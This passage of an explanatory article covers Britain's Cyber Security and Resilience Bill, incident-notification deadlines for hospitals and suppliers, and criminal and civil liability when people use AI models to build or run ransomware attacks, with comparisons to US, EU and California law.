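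Britain has had security regulations for essential services, including health, since 2018. A minister called them out of date in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a debate published by Westminster Brief. The bill would extend the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that regulated organisations would have to submit an initial report of an attack within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, even if the attack had not yet disrupted a service. Technology providers would then have to notify the customers whom the incident had probably harmed.

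A hospital could use such a warning to disconnect from a supplier before an attack spreads. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to solve a British test network, so a fast attack could be over before the first deadline. The warning might also ask staff to change their passwords, as many fraudulent messages do, so hospitals and suppliers would need to agree in advance on how to confirm that a notice is genuine.

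The bill was not yet law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on December 7. Compliance Hub expects the main duties to take effect around 2028, once ministers have made the detailed regulations.

### Legal responsibility

Computer-crime law applies to attackers whatever tool they use, so someone who directs a coding agent to encrypt a hospital's records is responsible for the attack. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access and deliberate damage to computers. It increases the maximum penalty if the attack impairs someone's medical care, and allows a life sentence if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

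Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is also an offence to make or obtain a program with the intention of using it in a computer crime. A person who obtains ransomware from a model and means to use it may therefore have broken the law before attacking anyone. A student who asks for the same code out of curiosity lacks that intention, so prosecutors would need evidence of the person's purpose, which might come from the conversation with the model.

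Security researchers have long asked for a clearer defence in British law for good-faith testing. A clause that appears in Westminster Brief would have ministers review the Computer Misuse Act 1990 within a year of the new bill becoming law. This matters more now that a researcher can have an agent examine many systems at once, perhaps including some whose owners never gave permission.

The model provider's legal position is less clear. Under the British Act, supplying a program is an offence if the supplier intends it for a computer crime or believes that someone is likely to use it for one. A seller who advertises a chatbot to criminals fits this description much better than a company that offers a general-purpose model and tries to stop misuse. A hospital that sued a provider for negligence would probably have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure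 caused the harm. Causation would be hard to show if the attacker could have got the same code elsewhere.

Some laws require developers to act before any attack. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models, although a developer can do little about copies that users have already downloaded. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

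Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a British government amendment of October 19 to the resilience bill, intended to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. According to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, ministers have also explored powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.
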